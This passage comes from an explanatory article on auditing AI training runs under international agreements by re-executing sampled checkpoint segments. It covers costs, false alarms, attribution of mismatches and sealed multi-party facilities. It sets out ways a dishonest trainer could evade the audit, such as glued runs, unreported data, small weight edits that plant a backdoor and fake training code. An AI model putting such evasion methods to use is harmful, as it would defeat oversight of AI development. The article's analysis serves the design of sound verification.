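or 1.3 per cent of the training compute. Choi and colleagues give this as the minimum cost of their method, and it doesn't include re-running any segments. Their main experiment trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Re-running just one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6 per cent.

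In the 10,000-segment example, the lightweight tests plus 20 re-runs at f = 1.5 would take 1.6 per cent of the training run's compute. Because the method allows small differences between weights, the trainer doesn't need deterministic kernels. The auditor still needs a sound tolerance for the re-runs.

The researchers simulated several kinds of forgery with GPT-2:

| Forgery | Evidence without re-running |
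|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data claimed before the join |
| Invented checkpoints that spread the jump over several segments | No memorization of the claimed data |
| Claimed data that the trainer skipped | Too many examples with a small rise in memorization, even when the trainer skipped only 5 per cent |
| Extra data that the trainer did not report | No sign in the memorization tests, but an unusually large change in the weights |

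The memorization tests cannot reveal unreported data because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. Re-running the segment that used the data did reveal it, but the auditor must first pick that segment. The audit would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and also small direct changes to the weights, such as those that plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues also suggest that a trainer might hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

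Deriving the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset is meant to stop the trainer from searching for data that leads to a chosen result. Changing one bit of one example then changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Like Shavit's advance commitment to the data, this doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

These tests have no proof of security, and a trainer who knows them can look for ways around them. Shavit sees one advantage for the auditor, because the trainer has to commit to a record without knowing which tests the auditor will use. An inspectorate could keep some tests secret, as he notes the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

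### False alarms

Honest trainers can fail an audit too. If an honest segment fails to match once in 1,000 times, an audit of 300 segments produces at least one mismatch with probability

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

The calculation is the same for a trainer who falsified one segment in 1,000, so an auditor cannot tell that trainer from an honest one whose hardware fails equally often by the number of mismatches alone.

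A mismatch rate of one in 1,000 is plausible even with deterministic software. Based on ByteDance's figures, 10,000 GPUs would have about one silent hardware error every eight days. A 100-day run would have about 12 errors, or slightly more than one per 1,000 segments if the run has 10,000 of them.

Most alarms will be false if few trainers cheat. Suppose an auditor checks 100 trainers, one of whom has falsified 100 of 10,000 segments. About 26 of the 99 honest trainers will have at least one mismatch, so about 26 of every 27 trainers who trigger an alarm will be honest.

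The auditor could investigate only when at least two of the 300 segments fail to match. This would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 26 to about 4 per cent, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting the dishonest trainer from 95 to about 80 per cent. A trainer with only one false segment would almost certainly escape detection.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch may come from a faulty chip, a mistake in the auditor's software or a deliberate violation, and auditors can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If states can easily dismiss mismatches as malfunctions, the audit becomes much less effective at deterring cheating. But the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every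 technical error as a violation, a danger Cankaya compares to the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

His argument for sampling relies on deterrence. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret should refrain when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

To deter a violation with a 95 per cent chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain. With a 26 per cent chance, it has to be almost four times the gain, and with a 3 per cent chance, more than 33 times. If the state can pass off half of its detected violations as hardware faults, the penalty has to double.

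Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He says the two sides should also agree in advance on a procedure that increases disclosure and investigation in levels and must end in a finding of either technical error or malice. He doesn't specify the levels. He treats the question of what an investigation involves as partly political, and asks readers what the procedure could borrow from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

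Some technical steps follow from existing methods, such as repeating the segment on other machines. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating it several times to see whether the recorded weights lie far outside the normal spread. They also suggest that the trainer could re-run the segment with more closely spaced checkpoints, so the auditor can focus on a smaller part. With deterministic kernels, the trainer and auditor can keep narrowing the search to one operation on one GPU, then test that GPU for faults.

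These steps would settle many cases, but a fault that appears once in millions of repetitions may never appear again. A trainer could then truthfully blame a faulty chip and be unable to prove it. One reader who replied to the working paper argued that a dishonest state could exploit this by keeping its violations about as rare as honest errors, so that inspectors get used to explaining them away. Escalation cannot solve this problem if the evidence is the same in both cases. The practical remedy is to make honest mismatches rarer by using exact replay and catching hardware errors during training.

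### What rival states would have to accept

Re-execution requires the weights, the training data and the code, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. The auditor needs to see the code because a match shows only that the program produces the recorded result. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A re-run of that code would match bit for bit, so someone has to check that the program trains the model.

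*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this need for code a major downside of re-execution. In some futures where states want such checks, the information could be as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons. The paper's ideal is a trusted data centre that reports only whether the declared computation is correct.

Shavit's version of such a centre is a cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same advanced chips, since nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In his design, each side relies on its own hardware:

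1. Devices on the network cables hash the data that enters and leaves the trainer's servers. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the trainer keeps the data.
2. The auditor later selects some hashes at random. The trainer brings the matching data into a sealed facility, normally inside the trainer's own data centre.
3. At least three small clusters in the facility repeat the computation. The trainer trusts one, the auditor another and a third party the last. They come from different suppliers and have no connection to outside networks.
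4. The clusters compare their results, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree. Both sides see the same short report, which might contain only the hashes of suspicious data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the first step, meant to reveal undeclared work. The paper does not address whether the declared work follows the rules.

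The fourth step brings back the problem of different hardware. The clusters should have as little in common as possible, so that one flaw cannot affect them all, but they have to produce identical results. Cankaya would use either emulation or untrusted GPUs of the same type as the trainer's. A small trusted device would give such a GPU the inputs but not the claimed result, so that a compromised GPU couldn't simply return the expected answer.

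*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a check that requires less exact agreement. The trainer must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for smuggling out the results of undeclared work.

Cankaya's working paper concerns a hypothetical agreement between the United States, China and other countries. It cites no existing law or treaty that requires re-execution, though one may exist.

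### The working paper's cost target

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the added equipment costing less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. The 9.5 per cent in the earlier example is instead a share of training compute. Shavit similarly expects trainers to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one. He adds that, in the history of arms control, very strict verification may have made states less likely to comply.

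Having three clusters repeat every segment would triple the auditor's compute, raising the example's total from 9.5 to 18.5 per cent of training compute. To keep up with the run, the three clusters together would need about 13.5 per cent as much computing capacity as the trainer, which suggests that they alone would exceed the 10 per cent target for hardware.

Cankaya thinks the sealed facility could be as small as three server racks. That may be enough for checking finished models, where the auditor can sample single forward passes, but training segments are much larger. If 10,000 GPUs complete 10,000 segments in 100 days, each segment takes 2,400 GPU-hours. At f = 1.5, a rack with 72 GPUs would take about 50 hours to re-run one segment and about 20 months to re-run 300.

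The total would fall below 1 per cent of training compute only if determinism added well under 1 per cent and the auditor re-ran much less. For example, a determinism overhead of 0.5 per cent plus re-running 30 of 10,000 segments on one cluster at f = 1.5 would use 0.95 per cent. Those 30 re-runs would have only a 26 per cent chance of including any of 100 false segments. With 100,000 shorter segments, the auditor could re-run 300 using the same compute and restore the 95 per cent chance, but the trainer would have to store or recreate ten times as many checkpoints.

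### The burden of keeping everything reproducible

The cost formula leaves out the engineering work. The reader who raised the problem of false alarms also objected that exact replay depends on the whole software stack: the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the compiler's automatic tuning, every custom kernel and the data pipeline. A single nondeterministic part or a routine update can prevent an exact match. Laboratories would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it for as long as the agreement lasted.

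This burden falls equally on permitted and forbidden work. The reader argued that if monitored machines are slower and harder to program, both honest and dishonest developers will move their serious work to machines outside the system. Re-execution can't detect that, because it checks only declared runs. An agreement would also need to keep track of chips and find hidden data centres, which Cankaya's paper does not cover.

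Some laboratories have already done much of this work without any audit. DeepSeek and ByteDance did it to find faults, and Google did it with PaLM. Baker and colleagues report that Google also trained Gemini 1 on "fully deterministic" infrastructure. Google's own chips made this easier because they were designed to give repeatable results. These examples are good evidence that very large models can be trained deterministically.

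They also weaken the claim that laboratories would have to freeze their software. A trainer can change versions between runs if it archives the old ones, and a short replay after each update would show whether the results still repeat. Checkpoints let the auditor start in the middle of a run, so the reader also went too far in arguing that training allows no sampled check that takes little compute because each step depends on those before it.

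A laboratory debugging its own run needs to be able to repeat it only for weeks or months afterwards, on its own machines and with the engineers who wrote the code. An auditor may need to repeat it years later, on another supplier's hardware, after the original GPUs and drivers have gone out of use. The laboratory can also switch determinism off when it gets in the way, but an audited developer could not. None of these laboratories has published the cost of keeping a complete training system reproducible for outsiders. Reproducible training also does not prevent another developer from using unmonitored machines.
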